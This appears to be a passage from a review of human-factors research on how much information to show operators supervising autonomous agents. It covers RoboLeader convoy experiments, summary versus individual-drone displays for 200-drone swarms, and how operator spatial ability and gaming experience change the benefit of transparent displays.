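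The group that saw the time had the highest scores for noticing and predicting, yet accepted far more bad advice than the group that saw only the reason. The task may partly explain this, because the detour was at least as safe as the planned road. An operator could accept a needless detour and still correctly predict a safe journey. The probes measured awareness of the convoy's surroundings and prospects, and participants could be well aware of both without having checked RoboLeader's advice.

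### Why a reason mattered little in experiment 2

In experiment 2, the three groups did not differ significantly in wrong acceptances, route scores or situation awareness. Even without a reason, participants accepted only one bad recommendation in six, so giving a reason could do little to reduce wrong acceptances. The hazards on the detour already gave participants grounds to refuse it.

Participants' more common mistake was to refuse good advice. When RoboLeader gave no reason, they wrongly refused 31% of the good recommendations, compared with 7% in experiment 1. Listing and weighting the hazards made no difference, although an agent's reasoning had raised hits in Mercado's plan-choice experiment. The list probably didn't help because it mostly repeated what participants could see on the map. Only the weights were new, and a participant who thought a sniper mattered more than an IED had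 no explanation of why RoboLeader weighted them differently.

Adding right and wrong acceptances together shows how willing each group was to follow the agent. A perfect operator would have accepted 12 of the 18 recommendations.

| Recommendations accepted (out of 18) | No reason | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Experiment 2 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 10.4 |

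In both experiments, people who saw the time accepted more recommendations, both good and bad, than people who saw only the reason, which is the pattern of an agreement bias. The extra acceptances did harm in experiment 1, where the reason alone had brought acceptances to the right level. In experiment 2, participants were refusing too much, so accepting more did not lower the route score. However, the differences in experiment 2 were small enough to be chance, so they only weakly support Wright and colleagues' claim that ambiguous information encouraged complacency there too.

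Like the convoy study, a 2021 paper by Bhaskara and colleagues raises this concern, reporting that transparency increased agreement bias. This bias does more harm as the agent becomes less reliable.

The decision times do little to explain the errors. In experiment 1, the group that made the best decisions also made the quickest wrong acceptances, averaging 6.1 seconds compared with about eight in the other two groups. Wright and colleagues suggest that quick wrong acceptances are a sign of complacency, which would make this group's errors the most complacent. But only 11 of its 20 members made any such errors, so the average may reflect a few quick people.

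Experiment 2 did give some sign that reading the messages hurts performance on other tasks. Participants who saw the time for every hazard spotted about 40 targets on the camera feeds, compared with 48 among those who saw only the reasons. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. These messages listed up to three hazards, each with a weight and a time, and were much longer than those in experiment 1, so overload is a more plausible explanation.

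Wright and colleagues warn against reading too much into a comparison of the two experiments, which seems to show that operators who know more about the road need less explanation. Participants in experiment 2 had one piece of information about the planned road and two about the detour, and earlier research on decisions suggests that this alone would make them more willing to reject the detour. The messages also contained weights that experiment 1 lacked. The map, the balance of reasons and the explanation therefore all differed between the experiments. In experiment 2, traits such as working memory also predicted wrong acceptances, while the type of message did not.

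### Information that operators left unused

Added information can also have no effect. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested three displays for monitoring a ground robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. The 45 participants, all college students, watched an icon of the robot move along a fixed path and answered questions about it. They made no decisions about what the robot should do.

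One group of 15 saw only the robot's current status, with green, yellow or red symbols for its battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The next group also saw coloured zones for shelling, radio conditions and terrain, which helped explain why the robot's resources rose or fell. The last group saw all of this, plus predictions of the robot's condition at the end of the route and fainter zones where information was uncertain.

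On the four SA probes the researchers compared across all three displays, average scores were 78% with status alone, 78% with the zones and 76% with the predictions and uncertainty. The overall test was significant, but no two displays differed significantly in follow-up comparisons. In a separate comparison using six probes, scores on the two richer displays were practically the same. Workload did not differ significantly either.

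The choice of questions makes the result look more negative than it was. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, people with the status display averaged 31%, those with the zones 86%, and those with the fullest display 79%. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the three-way comparison because the status display did not contain the answer, which they considered unfair to that group. Their decision was reasonable, but it removed the questions that the extra information was best suited to answer and left mostly questions about the status symbols, which everyone could see. The study therefore shows that the additions did not clearly improve or impair people's understanding of the basic information.

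The fullest display may have done no better than the one with zones because people given the most information relied on the simplest part of it. When the researchers asked which parts of the screen had been useful, 11 of the 15 people with the zone display named the zones. With the fullest display, 12 named the current status symbols and only three named the zones. Nobody mentioned the predictions or the uncertainty.

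Boyce and colleagues say the experiment is better treated as a pilot because the groups were so small. Predictions did help in the later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, whose display used red blocks next to an icon to show how severe a predicted loss would be. The 2015 display showed predictions by repeating the four status symbols in a second set. That set may have looked too much like the first, and Boyce and colleagues suggest making the predictions more distinct.

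### Bad information or too much information

Supporters of transparency can reply that all these results show problems only with particular pieces of information. Nobody told the convoy participants how to use the time of a report, and the robot's predictions were easy to overlook. A designer could fix either fault and keep the display transparent. Bhaskara comes close to this position, arguing that researchers need to specify which types of information help an operator in a given context.

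Experiment 1 supports much of the reply. Showing the reason and showing the time both made RoboLeader more transparent, but they had opposite effects on how often people accepted bad recommendations. Even people who saw both accepted slightly fewer bad recommendations than people who saw neither. The uncertainty notes in Mercado's experiment also concerned the limits of the agent's information, but they described a weakness in the plan, whereas operators given a time of report must work out whether there is one.

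However, not every harmful addition was obviously ambiguous. Bhaskara describes another experiment by Wright and colleagues, from 2015, in which participants chose among three routes for a team of soldiers on foot and had no other task. The richest display added a bar graph of how each choice would affect the team's resource use over the whole mission. Bhaskara reports that performance worsened when the researchers added information beyond the agent's reasoning, even though this forecast seems clear and relevant.

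The reply also risks becoming impossible to disprove. If supporters classify information as bad whenever it fails, their claim that transparency helps means only that helpful information helps. A designer can use the reply only if it identifies the bad information before the experiment. Wright and colleagues did predict that the time of report would do harm, but they expected the harm to come mainly from overload, and their workload results do not support that.

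The convoy experiments are enough to reject the views that more information is always better and that showing an agent's reasoning generally makes people complacent. They cannot show whether ambiguity or the amount of information misled participants, because adding the time of report increased both and the researchers did not measure how crowded the screen was. A further experiment could teach half of the participants how to use the time, for instance by comparing it with the time of the commander's latest message. If their wrong acceptances fell back to the level of the group that saw only the reason, ambiguity would be the likely cause. Another group could see an addition of the same length with a plain meaning, such as a warning that the commander's latest message contradicts the report. If this group also accepted more bad advice, the problem would be the amount of information.

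## The case for summarising large groups

It is hard to limit the amount of information on a display when one person supervises hundreds of agents. RoboLeader's convoy had three vehicles, so each could have its own icon without filling the map. With four groups of 200 drones, an individual-agents display shows 800 moving icons. A summary display instead uses a few symbols to show the state of each group, such as its position, its spread, or how many of its members support a particular plan.

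In a swarm, each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours and surroundings, and the group's behaviour emerges from these rules. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, points out that the operator usually cannot give orders to a single robot. The position of any one robot is therefore mainly useful as evidence about the group. If a display shows 200 robots as separate dots, the operator has to work out by eye what the group is doing, which a computer could often calculate directly.

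The computer sometimes lacks the data to draw every robot. Walker notes that limited bandwidth, delays and cheap hardware often prevent a swarm from reporting every member's state in real time, and that a complete picture might overwhelm the operator anyway. Brown and Goodrich (2014), in *Limited Bandwidth Recognition of Collective Behaviors in Bio-Inspired Swarms*, complained that researchers had mostly ignored how to tell what a swarm is doing without observing every agent.

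However, a summary leaves out whatever its designer did not think to include. If a group splits in two, an ellipse around all of it is centred on the empty space between the halves. A count of the drones that support a site does not show that a dozen of them have lost contact with the rest. With an individual-agents display, the operator might notice either problem even if no one had planned for it.

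### Earlier tests of swarm displays

People are fairly good at seeing what a moving group is doing, which weakens the case for summaries. In *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), participants tried to recognise three behaviours against background noise: rendezvous (the robots gather at one place), flocking (they travel together) and dispersion (they spread out). They did well with all three, and best with rendezvous.

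*Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion*, which used groups of triangles to represent robots, reports that people misjudge the centre of a stationary group, and that the error depends on which way the group seems to be heading. A display that calculates and marks the centre would avoid this error.

Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, asked people to predict what a swarm would do next, using one of four displays. One showed every robot, another showed only the group's average position and an ellipse around it, and two showed a small subset of "leader" robots, either at the group's edge or spaced through it. People predicted as accurately with the ellipse as with the full display, but less accurately with the leaders. Drawing fewer robots is evidently a poor way to summarise a swarm, because the operator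 has to guess the rest from a sample, whereas the ellipse describes the whole group. The ellipse did no better than the full display when all the data were available, so the result supports a summary most clearly where bandwidth is limited.

Displays that show individual agents can also be improved without turning them into summaries. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) studied operators who guided a swarm in search of targets using delayed information. The delay made control harder, but a display that predicted each robot's position 20 seconds ahead removed most of the harm. "Neglect benevolence" is the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command so that it can settle before the next one.

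Two other comparisons gave conflicting results. In *Motion perception of biological swarms*, Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues (2015) studied how people perceive the structure of groups that move like animals, and abstract displays did at least as well as individual ones. In a 2018 experiment by Roundtree's group, operators had to send a swarm to a place or keep it away from one, sometimes with obstacles in the way, and they did worse with abstract displays. This is probably because operators need to know where the group's edges are to steer it around an obstacle, but not if they only have to judge what the group is doing.

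This evidence is limited. Roundtree's group counted only six evaluations of how transparency affects people working with swarms that move together, and one for robot "colonies" that share information at a central base. In a dissertation reporting four user studies, Walker concludes that how a display summarises a swarm significantly affects how well people can work with it. The type of summary may matter as much as having one at all.

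### One decision by 200 drones

Roundtree and colleagues made the fullest comparison, which also supplied several of the SA probes described earlier. Its four collectives of 200 drones searched about two square kilometres of a city. The task is modelled on a honeybee colony looking for a new nest. Scouts inspect possible sites and return to recruit others, and the colony moves when enough scouts agree.

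Each collective starts from a hub and can search within 500 metres of it. The drones are "uncommitted" at first, meaning they are exploring. When a drone finds a site, it estimates its value and returns to the hub to report. It may then enter the "favouring" state, in which it rechecks the site from time to time and recruits other drones inside the hub.

When 30% of the collective (60 drones) favours one site, the collective commits to it. When support reaches 50% (100 drones), the hub moves there and the collective starts searching again from its new position. The participant had to get each collective to the most valuable site within range, twice.

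The operator had three commands:

- *Investigate* moves ten uncommitted drones into favouring a chosen site. The operator can repeat it to add more.
- *Abandon* makes the collective ignore a site and returns the drones that favour it to the uncommitted state. It stays in force unless the operator cancels it.
- *Decide* ends the search and sends the collective to a chosen site. It works only if at least 30% of the drones already support that site.

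Suppose a collective has found a site worth 80 close to its hub and another worth 95 near the limit of its range. Drones that visit the near site get back sooner and have more chances to recruit. The algorithm partly corrects for this, but the near site may still lead by 50 supporters to 30. Without help, the collective could soon commit to the worse site. An operator who notices can issue *investigate* three times for the distant site, which brings it to 60 supporters if nothing else changes, and then issue *decide*. Abandoning the near site would also stop its lead from growing. The commands take effect only as drones pass through the hub, so an operator who notices late may not be able to change the outcome.

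The operator also had to watch for conflicts between collectives. Some sites lay within range of more than one hub, so two collectives could choose the same site. If they did, the first to arrive took it and the other went back. A situation awareness probe interrupted the operator's work about once a minute.

### What the two displays showed

The individual-agents display drew all 800 drones on the map. Yellow drones were uncommitted, green ones favoured a site, and blue ones had committed or were moving. Each site was a green rectangle that became brighter as the site's value rose. Drones flying back and forth formed streams between a hub and the sites it favoured, so an operator could often see where support was building.

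The summary display showed hubs and sites but not individual drones. Each hub was a rectangle with four quarters, marked U, F, C and X for uncommitted, favouring, committed and executing, and a quarter became brighter as more drones entered that state. Each site was a square. Its upper part showed the site's value in green, and its lower part showed in blue how much support the site had from the collective that supported it most. A blue outline appeared around a site when support passed 30%. When a collective began to move, its outline moved across the map to the new site.

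Both displays offered the same commands, a log of commands in force, messages explaining why a command had failed, and pop-up windows with exact numbers. Clicking on a hub outlined the sites within its range.

The two displays therefore offered different kinds of information. The summary display left out the positions of the drones but added information about the decision. Its users could see at a glance how strongly a site was supported and when *decide* would work. Users of the other display had to judge this from the streams of drones or open a window. Roundtree and colleagues call the summary display more transparent because people understood more and performed better with it, and their results seemed to depend less on individual ability.

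### Awareness and choices

The comparison covers 28 people with each display and the first 12 decisions each of them made. A choice is correct if the collective moved to the most valuable site available.

| Measure | Individual-agents display | Summary display |
|---|---|---|
| SA probes correct, all levels | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Level 1 (perception) | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Level 2 (comprehension) | 72.3% | 88.4% |
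| Level 3 (projection) | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Correct choices, all decisions | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Correct choices, easy decisions | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Correct choices, hard decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% |
| Time per decision | 4.32 minutes | 3.97 minutes |

The best sites were further from the hub in the hard decisions. All these differences were statistically significant. The awareness gap was very large, at more than one and a half times the usual spread of scores within a group. Self-ratings agreed with the probes, and the average SART score was 6.7 for the summary display and 4.6 for the other display. People who used the summary display also said they understood the collectives better.

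The result for correct choices means that people made 84 mistakes in 336 decisions with the individual-agents display and 39 with the summary. Site values ran from 67 to 100, and the average value of the chosen site was 90.3 with the individual-agents display and 92.1 with the summary. That difference was not significant, so people who missed the best site must usually have chosen one nearly as good. Missing the best site might not matter in a search for a landing place, but it would matter if only one site had survivors.

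The time saving of about 21 seconds per decision is less certain than the gain in awareness. The tests of time and correct choices treated all 336 decisions per display as independent, although each person made 12 of them. One person's decisions tend to be similar, so these tests overstate how certain the results are. The difference in correct choices was large enough that it would probably remain significant in a test that accounted for this, but the difference in time was barely significant and might not. The awareness tests used one score per person, so they don't have this problem.

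Workload results were mixed. The overall NASA-TLX score was a little lower with the summary display (57 against 62), but mental demand was significantly higher. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that users of the summary had to work harder to follow what a collective was doing because they could not watch it happen. They also conclude from the NASA-TLX performance scores that these users felt less successful, but this is probably a misreading. A low score on the usual NASA-TLX performance scale means that people think they did well, and the same users rated their performance slightly higher on another questionnaire.

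### What the operator added

In simulations with no operator, the collectives chose the best site about 74% of the time and took 4.8 minutes per decision. Operators using the individual-agents display chose correctly 75% of the time and decided about half a minute faster than the collectives did alone. Operators using the summary display raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points and were about 50 seconds faster.

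This comparison may be the most useful in the study, because it shows whether the display let the operator contribute anything. Roundtree and colleagues report that operators significantly outperformed the simulation with both displays. For the individual-agents display, the significance seems to come from how they recorded the data. Each human decision scored either 0 or 100, while each simulation score was an average over several decisions, with a median of 70. The test compares ranks, and three-quarters of the human scores were 100, so these ranked above most of the simulated scores. On average, the operators succeeded 75% of the time and the simulation 73.7%, which gives little reason to think that the operators helped.

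It is not clear why operators with the individual-agents display added so little. They used their commands, but gave fewer *abandon* and *decide* commands than operators with the summary. The blue outline may have prompted operators with the summary to step in, since it showed when *decide* became available. When operators in either group issued *decide*, they did so about 40 seconds after the collective had committed, so the outline does not seem to have made each response faster.

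One result counted against the summary display. When people told a collective to abandon a site, it was the best one available 43.6% of the time with the summary display, against 32.4% with the other display. The difference was not significant, and individuals varied from 0 to 100% with both displays, so it may be chance. It still deserves attention because an *abandon* command can rule out the best site. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the summary made a site's value harder to see by giving it only half of the icon. Some of these commands may also have been sensible, if the operator wanted to keep one collective away from a site that another was about to take.

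Drawing every drone could also confuse operators. When a hub moved, a few drones sometimes missed the message and stayed behind, still visiting a site that the operator had told the collective to abandon. An operator who saw them could easily think the command had failed. The pop-up windows of both displays showed these drones as a small amount of remaining support, and some operators issued the command again although once was enough. The information was accurate but had no bearing on the decision.

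### Two universities and two studies

Separate studies tested the two displays. The 28 people who used the summary display were at Vanderbilt University, and the 28 who used the individual-agents display were at Oregon State University. The Oregon State study began with 33 participants but lost five, four of them to software failures. Because people were not randomly assigned to displays, the difference in results could come from the displays, the people, or anything else that differed between the studies.

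The known differences between the participants do not seem to favour the summary. Both groups were mostly aged 18 to 30 and spent similar amounts of time on computers. The Oregon State group rated itself higher on video games (4.6 against 3.6 out of 7), scored slightly higher on mental rotation (12.4 against 10.9 out of 24) and included more people with postgraduate degrees. If these traits helped at all, they should have helped the Oregon State group, which did worse. The groups could still have differed in motivation and quality of training, but the study measured neither.

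The studies also used different software and monitors of different sizes, and Roundtree and colleagues did not know the size of the Vanderbilt screen. A metre of ground took up about 2.3 pixels at Vanderbilt and 2.0 at Oregon State.

Practice is a more serious concern. The first report states that everyone began with the same algorithm. But according to a second analysis published that September, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), the Vanderbilt participants also used an older algorithm, in random order with the one under comparison. Some of them had therefore completed a full trial, including its SA probes, before the trial used in the comparison, while everyone at Oregon State was doing the task for the first time.

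Even if the groups had been identical, the experiment could not show that removing the drones helped, because the summary display also had the support level on each site, the outline at 30% and the moving outline. The labels may also have mattered. Both displays used Roman numerals for collectives and ordinary numbers for sites, and Roundtree and colleagues report that users of the individual-agents display often mixed them up. On that display, hubs and sites were both plain rectangles with a label in the middle. A person who confuses Collective III with Target 3 will fail a question such as "What collectives are investigating Target 3?" even if they can see the drones clearly. This could explain part of the gap at level 1, which was the widest of the three.

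The probes also favoured people who used the pop-up windows, because 16 of the 24 depended on numbers found there. People with the summary used the windows so much that their screens were slightly more cluttered by the study's measure. Some of their advantage in awareness may come from having the right window open when a probe arrived.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of three displays on the same equipment: the drones with plain icons, the drones with richer icons, or the richer icons alone. If the two displays with richer icons gave similar results, that would suggest that showing the drones does no harm and that the benefit comes from the added information. Until someone runs that experiment, this summary display as a whole probably helped people with this task. In the 2021 journal version, Roundtree and colleagues still conclude that the abstract display gave better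 transparency and higher performance.

### When the collective cannot decide alone

The September analysis covered the same 56 people and added a baseline algorithm, under which the drones could find and assess sites but could not reach agreement. The operator had to build support for a site and issue *decide* every time. If the summary helped only because it suited an algorithm that needed little operator input, its advantage should have shrunk with the baseline.

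| Measure | Collective can decide: individual | Collective can decide: summary | Operator must decide: individual | Operator must decide: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA probes correct | 65.3% | 89.9% | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Correct choices | 75.0% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Time per decision (minutes) | 4.32 | 3.97 | 5.67 | 5.32 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 62.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 50.6 |
| Best site among those abandoned | 32.4% | 43.6% | 18.6% | 21.0% |

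With both algorithms, operators had better awareness and chose correctly more often when they used the summary display. Roundtree and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no single pairing of algorithm and display was best, although they had expected the best algorithm and the best display from their earlier work to make the best system. The summary display was fastest when the collective could decide for itself, but most accurate and least demanding when the operator had to decide. The individual-agents display needed fewer *abandon* and *decide* commands, which made it more usable in this respect.

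The comparison also helps show whether lack of practice explains the gap. At Oregon State, level 1 scores rose from 58.6% to 80% with the baseline algorithm, which participants always used second. They may have noticed more because they had to run the decision themselves, or because they had learned the screen and stopped confusing the labels. Either way, much of their initial deficit in perception was not an unavoidable result of drawing 800 drones. However, their level 2 scores fell from 72.3% to 65.2%, while those of the summary's users rose slightly to 91.4%. Unfamiliarity with the screen is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the Vanderbilt participants had by then completed two earlier trials and the others only one.

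People abandoned the best site less often with the baseline algorithm, whichever display they used. With the summary display, the worrying rate of 43.6% fell by about half, perhaps because operators who had to build support for a site paid closer attention to its value. Making the operator decide added about 80 seconds to each decision with either display. Correct choices rose by 4.5 percentage points with the summary but did not change with the individual-agents display, remaining at about the level the better algorithm had reached without an operator.

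## How operator ability might change the benefit

The summary display raised average awareness in the drone comparison by about 25 percentage points. Everyone might have improved by roughly that much, or some people might have improved a lot and others hardly at all. Researchers have made three predictions about who gains from a better display.

A display may *compensate* for low ability by doing work that weaker operators find hard and stronger operators can do in their heads. Weaker operators then benefit most. For example, a map that marks where each camera is pointing helps people who struggle to match a camera view to a map. A display may instead *enhance* high ability, if only stronger operators can take in the extra information and still keep up with the task. Or it may *equalise* performance, so that ability no longer predicts it.

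### One equation for all three

A single equation can express all of these predictions:

performance = b0 + b1(transparency) + b2(ability) + b3(transparency × ability)

Transparency is 0 for a plain display and 1 for a transparent one. Ability is the operator's distance from the average in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores), so an average operator scores 0. The coefficient b0 is the average operator's performance with the plain display, b1 is what transparency adds for that operator, and b2 is what each extra standard deviation of ability adds with the plain display. The moderation, b3, is the change in the benefit of transparency for each extra standard deviation of ability, so an operator's benefit is b1 + b3 × ability.

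The scores below are invented, calculated using b0 = 60, b1 = 10 and b2 = 10. The low-ability operator is one standard deviation below average, and the high-ability operator is one above.

| Display and prediction | b3 | Low-ability score | High-ability score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | n/a | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Transparent, same benefit for everyone | 0 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Transparent, compensates | −5 | 65 | 75 | 10 |
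| Transparent, enhances | +5 | 55 | 85 | 30 |
| Transparent, equalises | −10 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The two operators average 70 with the transparent display in every case, so an experiment that reports only averages cannot distinguish between the predictions. b3 must be negative for compensation and positive for enhancement. Equalising is an extreme form of compensation in which b3 = −b2.

A display can equalise scores while lowering the stronger operator's score. If b1 were 5 instead of 10, for example, both operators would score 65 with the equalising display, but the stronger one would score higher with the plain display. A test that is too easy can also produce a negative b3, because an operator who already answers 95% of the probes correctly can gain at most five percentage points.

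The prediction that transparent displays equalise operators' performance comes mainly from Roundtree and colleagues, who argue that the summary display let operators with different capabilities "perform relatively the same". They count this towards the display's transparency, so the prediction is partly true by definition unless researchers judge transparency by what the display contains.

### Evidence from teaching

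When the effect of a treatment depends on the person, psychologists call this an aptitude-treatment interaction. In education, the treatment might be a teaching method or a type of diagram. Psychologists have been interested in such interactions since at least 1957, when Cronbach, in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, urged researchers who compared treatments to work with those who studied differences between people.

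Kühl, Fehringer and Münzer (2022), in *Unifying the Ability-as-Compensator and Ability-as-Enhancer Hypotheses*, trace two of the predictions to Mayer and Sims's 1994 work on learning from pictures. In this literature, "compensator" refers to the learner's ability, which makes up for a poor picture. A better picture should therefore help low-ability learners most, which is also the result expected if a display compensates for low ability.

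Spatial ability matters for learning from pictures. In *Spatial Ability*, Höffler (2010) combined 27 experiments and found a correlation of 0.34 between spatial ability and learning. Moving pictures and three-dimensional illustrations significantly helped learners with low spatial ability. In two experiments by Höffler and Leutner (2011), reported in *The role of spatial ability in learning from instructional animations*, only students with low spatial ability learned poorly from a series of still pictures. With an animation, learning no longer depended on spatial ability, so the animation compensated for low ability. But the average result was no better with the animation, which suggests that the gain for weaker students may have come with some loss for stronger ones.

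However, according to Kühl and colleagues, four of the 19 studies in Höffler's analysis found that better pictures helped high-ability learners more, and five found no significant interaction. They propose that both patterns are parts of a single curve, in which people with very low ability cannot use even a good picture, people with high ability can manage with a poor one, and those in the middle benefit most from better pictures.

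To test this, Kühl and colleagues pooled data from 850 students who had used either a still picture or an animation to learn how a planet speeds up as it approaches the sun. The table shows the animation's advantage in standard deviations.

| Spatial ability | Remembering facts | Applying the law to new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| High | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The small benefit at the top of the ability range fits compensation. The evidence for enhancement at the bottom is weaker, because the margins of error for the low and medium groups overlap widely. But if the curve is real, two laboratories could test the same display and find opposite signs for b3 if one recruited from the lower half of the range and the other from the upper. A study covering the whole range might find a b3 near zero and miss the large benefit in the middle. Kühl and colleagues therefore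 add squared terms to the equation, so that the benefit can rise and then fall as ability increases.

### When help gets in the way

Research on prior knowledge suggests that the display could help some people and harm others, which is a stronger pattern than any in the invented table. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviews evidence that guidance which helps beginners can hinder experts. Beginners need the guidance because unfamiliar material can overload working memory. Experts already have the knowledge in long-term memory and must spend effort matching the guidance to it. In an example from *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), explanatory text inside a diagram helped inexperienced trainees, but experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone.

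Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. More support improved learning by about 0.5 standard deviations for people with little prior knowledge and reduced it by about 0.4 for people with a lot. In the invented example, a b3 of −15 would produce a similar pattern, raising the low-ability operator from 50 to 75 and lowering the high-ability operator from 70 to 65.

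The comparison with supervision has limits. Students usually take a test after the lesson, while operators act with the display in front of them. Expertise also makes only some of the displayed information redundant. An experienced convoy commander does not need to read that fog is dangerous, but cannot know from experience that RoboLeader is relying on a four-hour-old fog report. Expertise reversal therefore seems more likely when a display explains the task than when it shows the information the agent is currently using.

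### Spatial ability and levels of autonomy

An earlier RoboLeader study offers evidence from robot supervision, but it varied how much the agent did, not how much it explained. *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) had 30 people each complete three convoy missions while watching camera feeds for armed people and vehicles. In the manual mission, participants kept the three vehicles properly spaced and changed the routes themselves. In the semi-autonomous mission, RoboLeader managed the spacing. In the fully autonomous mission, it also recommended new routes, which participants could accept or change. The screen went blank five times per mission to test participants' situation awareness.

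| Measure | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| SA probes correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

Both levels of help significantly improved detection and reduced workload, but the differences in situation awareness could be due to chance. The effects depended on spatial orientation ability. The 15 people with lower ability detected more threats with each increase in autonomy. The 15 with higher ability did best in the semi-autonomous mission, then fell to about the others' level when RoboLeader also handled the routes. Because the groups were equal in size and the overall average fell by 1.8 points, the higher-ability group's average must have fallen by at least 3.6 points.

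Awareness followed a similar pattern. In the manual mission, the stronger group answered 84% of the probes correctly and the weaker group 57%. With RoboLeader's help, the weaker group nearly caught up, while the stronger group did not appear to benefit. If the equation used autonomy instead of transparency, b3 would be negative.

Neither interaction appeared with the cube test, perhaps because the convoy task depends less on rotating objects. But with only 30 people and several traits examined, a pattern found on only one of the two spatial tests could also be partly due to chance.

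Wright and colleagues suggest that highly skilled operators disengaged at the highest level of autonomy because the task no longer held their attention. The eye-tracking data offer little support for this explanation. The overall number and length of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) did not differ significantly by spatial ability at any level of autonomy. Changes in pupil size suggested that people who rated their own attentional control highly made less effort as autonomy increased, but that interaction was not significant either, and attentional control is a different trait from spatial ability.

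Transparency may not work the same way. Autonomy takes work away from the operator, and here it lowered workload by more than 20 points, but transparency often adds something to read. A display that calculates a swarm's support for each site may act like autonomy and help weaker operators most, whereas a list of weighted reasons may be useful only to people with attention to spare. Researchers can therefore predict the sign of b3 only after identifying what work a display saves or adds and which ability that work requires.

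### Do gamers plan better routes because of spatial ability?

Gaming experience and spatial ability tend to go together, so an apparent benefit of one may be due to the other. In *The Role of Spatial Ability in the Relationship Between Video Game Experience and Route Effectiveness*, Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues (2008) studied 60 pairs of students. In each pair, one student planned routes for a ground vehicle and the other for a drone, over a 1:35 scale model of a town. Members of the research team secretly moved the vehicles to simulate autonomy. Some objectives were accessible only to the ground vehicle and others only to the drone. Each pair's score was the number of objectives that the correct vehicle reached.

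Schuster and colleagues tested whether gaming improves routes by improving spatial ability. This is called mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third. If it occurs here, gaming should predict both spatial ability and route scores, and its link with route scores should shrink once the analysis accounts for spatial ability.

| Correlation | Ground-vehicle operators | Drone operators |
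|---|---|---|
| Gaming and route score | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Gaming and spatial ability | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Spatial ability and route score | 0.55 | 0.17 |

For the ground-vehicle operators, taking spatial ability into account halved the link between gaming and route scores, from 0.42 to 0.21, and the link was no longer significant. For the drone operators, neither gaming nor spatial ability significantly predicted the score. Schuster and colleagues think this was because no-fly zones left the drone with few possible routes, so planning them took less spatial skill. The difference between the two roles is more convincing for spatial ability than for gaming, because with 60 people in each role, the gap between the gaming links (0.42 and 0.19) could easily be chance.

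These correlations could arise even if gaming does not improve spatial ability, because people with good spatial ability may enjoy games more and therefore play more. Schuster and colleagues cite experiments that support some effect of gaming, including one from 1985 in which beginners who trained on video games improved more on spatial tests than a comparison group. They did not include game training in their own study but recommended it for future work.

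Schuster and colleagues studied mediation, asking why gamers planned better routes. Everyone used the same kind of map, so the study cannot show moderation, which here would mean that a more transparent display helped gamers more or less than other people.

### What a gaming score measures

A more recent study tested 62 qualified pilots who had never flown a drone. Half played action games for at least five hours a week, and half played video games for less than one. Each steered a simulated drone through a series of gates, and the simulator froze for six questions, such as which way the next gate lay and how much time remained. The gamers answered 3.7 questions correctly on average, compared with 2.8 for the others, and gave their correct answers in about half the time (1.1 seconds against 2.1). They crashed as often as the others but were more likely to finish the course.

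This is good evidence that the gamers kept better track of what was on this screen, but it is less clear why. The course was the racing mode of a consumer flight simulator, which is much like a video game, so the gamers may simply have known where to look for the clock and the next gate. The gamers also included fewer women (three, compared with seven of the non-gamers), and none of the ten women finished the course, while 42% of the men did. Each participant flew one drone by hand, which is a different job from supervising several that fly themselves.

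Gaming scores also measure different things in different studies. Schuster and colleagues asked one question about familiarity with "any type of video games", including familiarity from watching them. Wright and colleagues asked how often people played and which kinds of game, and they grouped people who played puzzle games every day with people who never played. In the drone comparison, participants rated their own skill.

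Even an accurate count of gaming hours would combine several things that lead to different predictions. If gaming reflects spatial skill, a display that reduces the need for spatial reasoning should help gamers less than other people. But gamers may gain more from a detailed display if gaming reflects practice at searching busy screens, because they can find the information they need. Wright and colleagues found some sign of such practice. Frequent players of action games looked more often at the camera feeds from the drone and the uncrewed ground vehicle, and scored higher on the SA probes overall.

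Gamers' attitudes to automation could also affect their results. Wright and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Cummings and colleagues in which frequent gamers collaborated more with automated systems. If this reflects a bias towards agreeing with the automation, gamers would look skilled in any experiment where the agent was usually right. People also choose whether to play, so gamers may differ from others in age, sex, free time or enjoyment of this kind of task. Randomly assigning non-gamers to play or not would separate the effects of practice from those of who chooses to play. Measuring spatial ability, familiarity with the controls and trust in automation separately would help to explain any remaining difference.

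### Selection, training or an adaptive display

An organisation could respond to differences in ability by choosing operators carefully, training them, or giving different people different displays. The best choice depends on the values in the equation.

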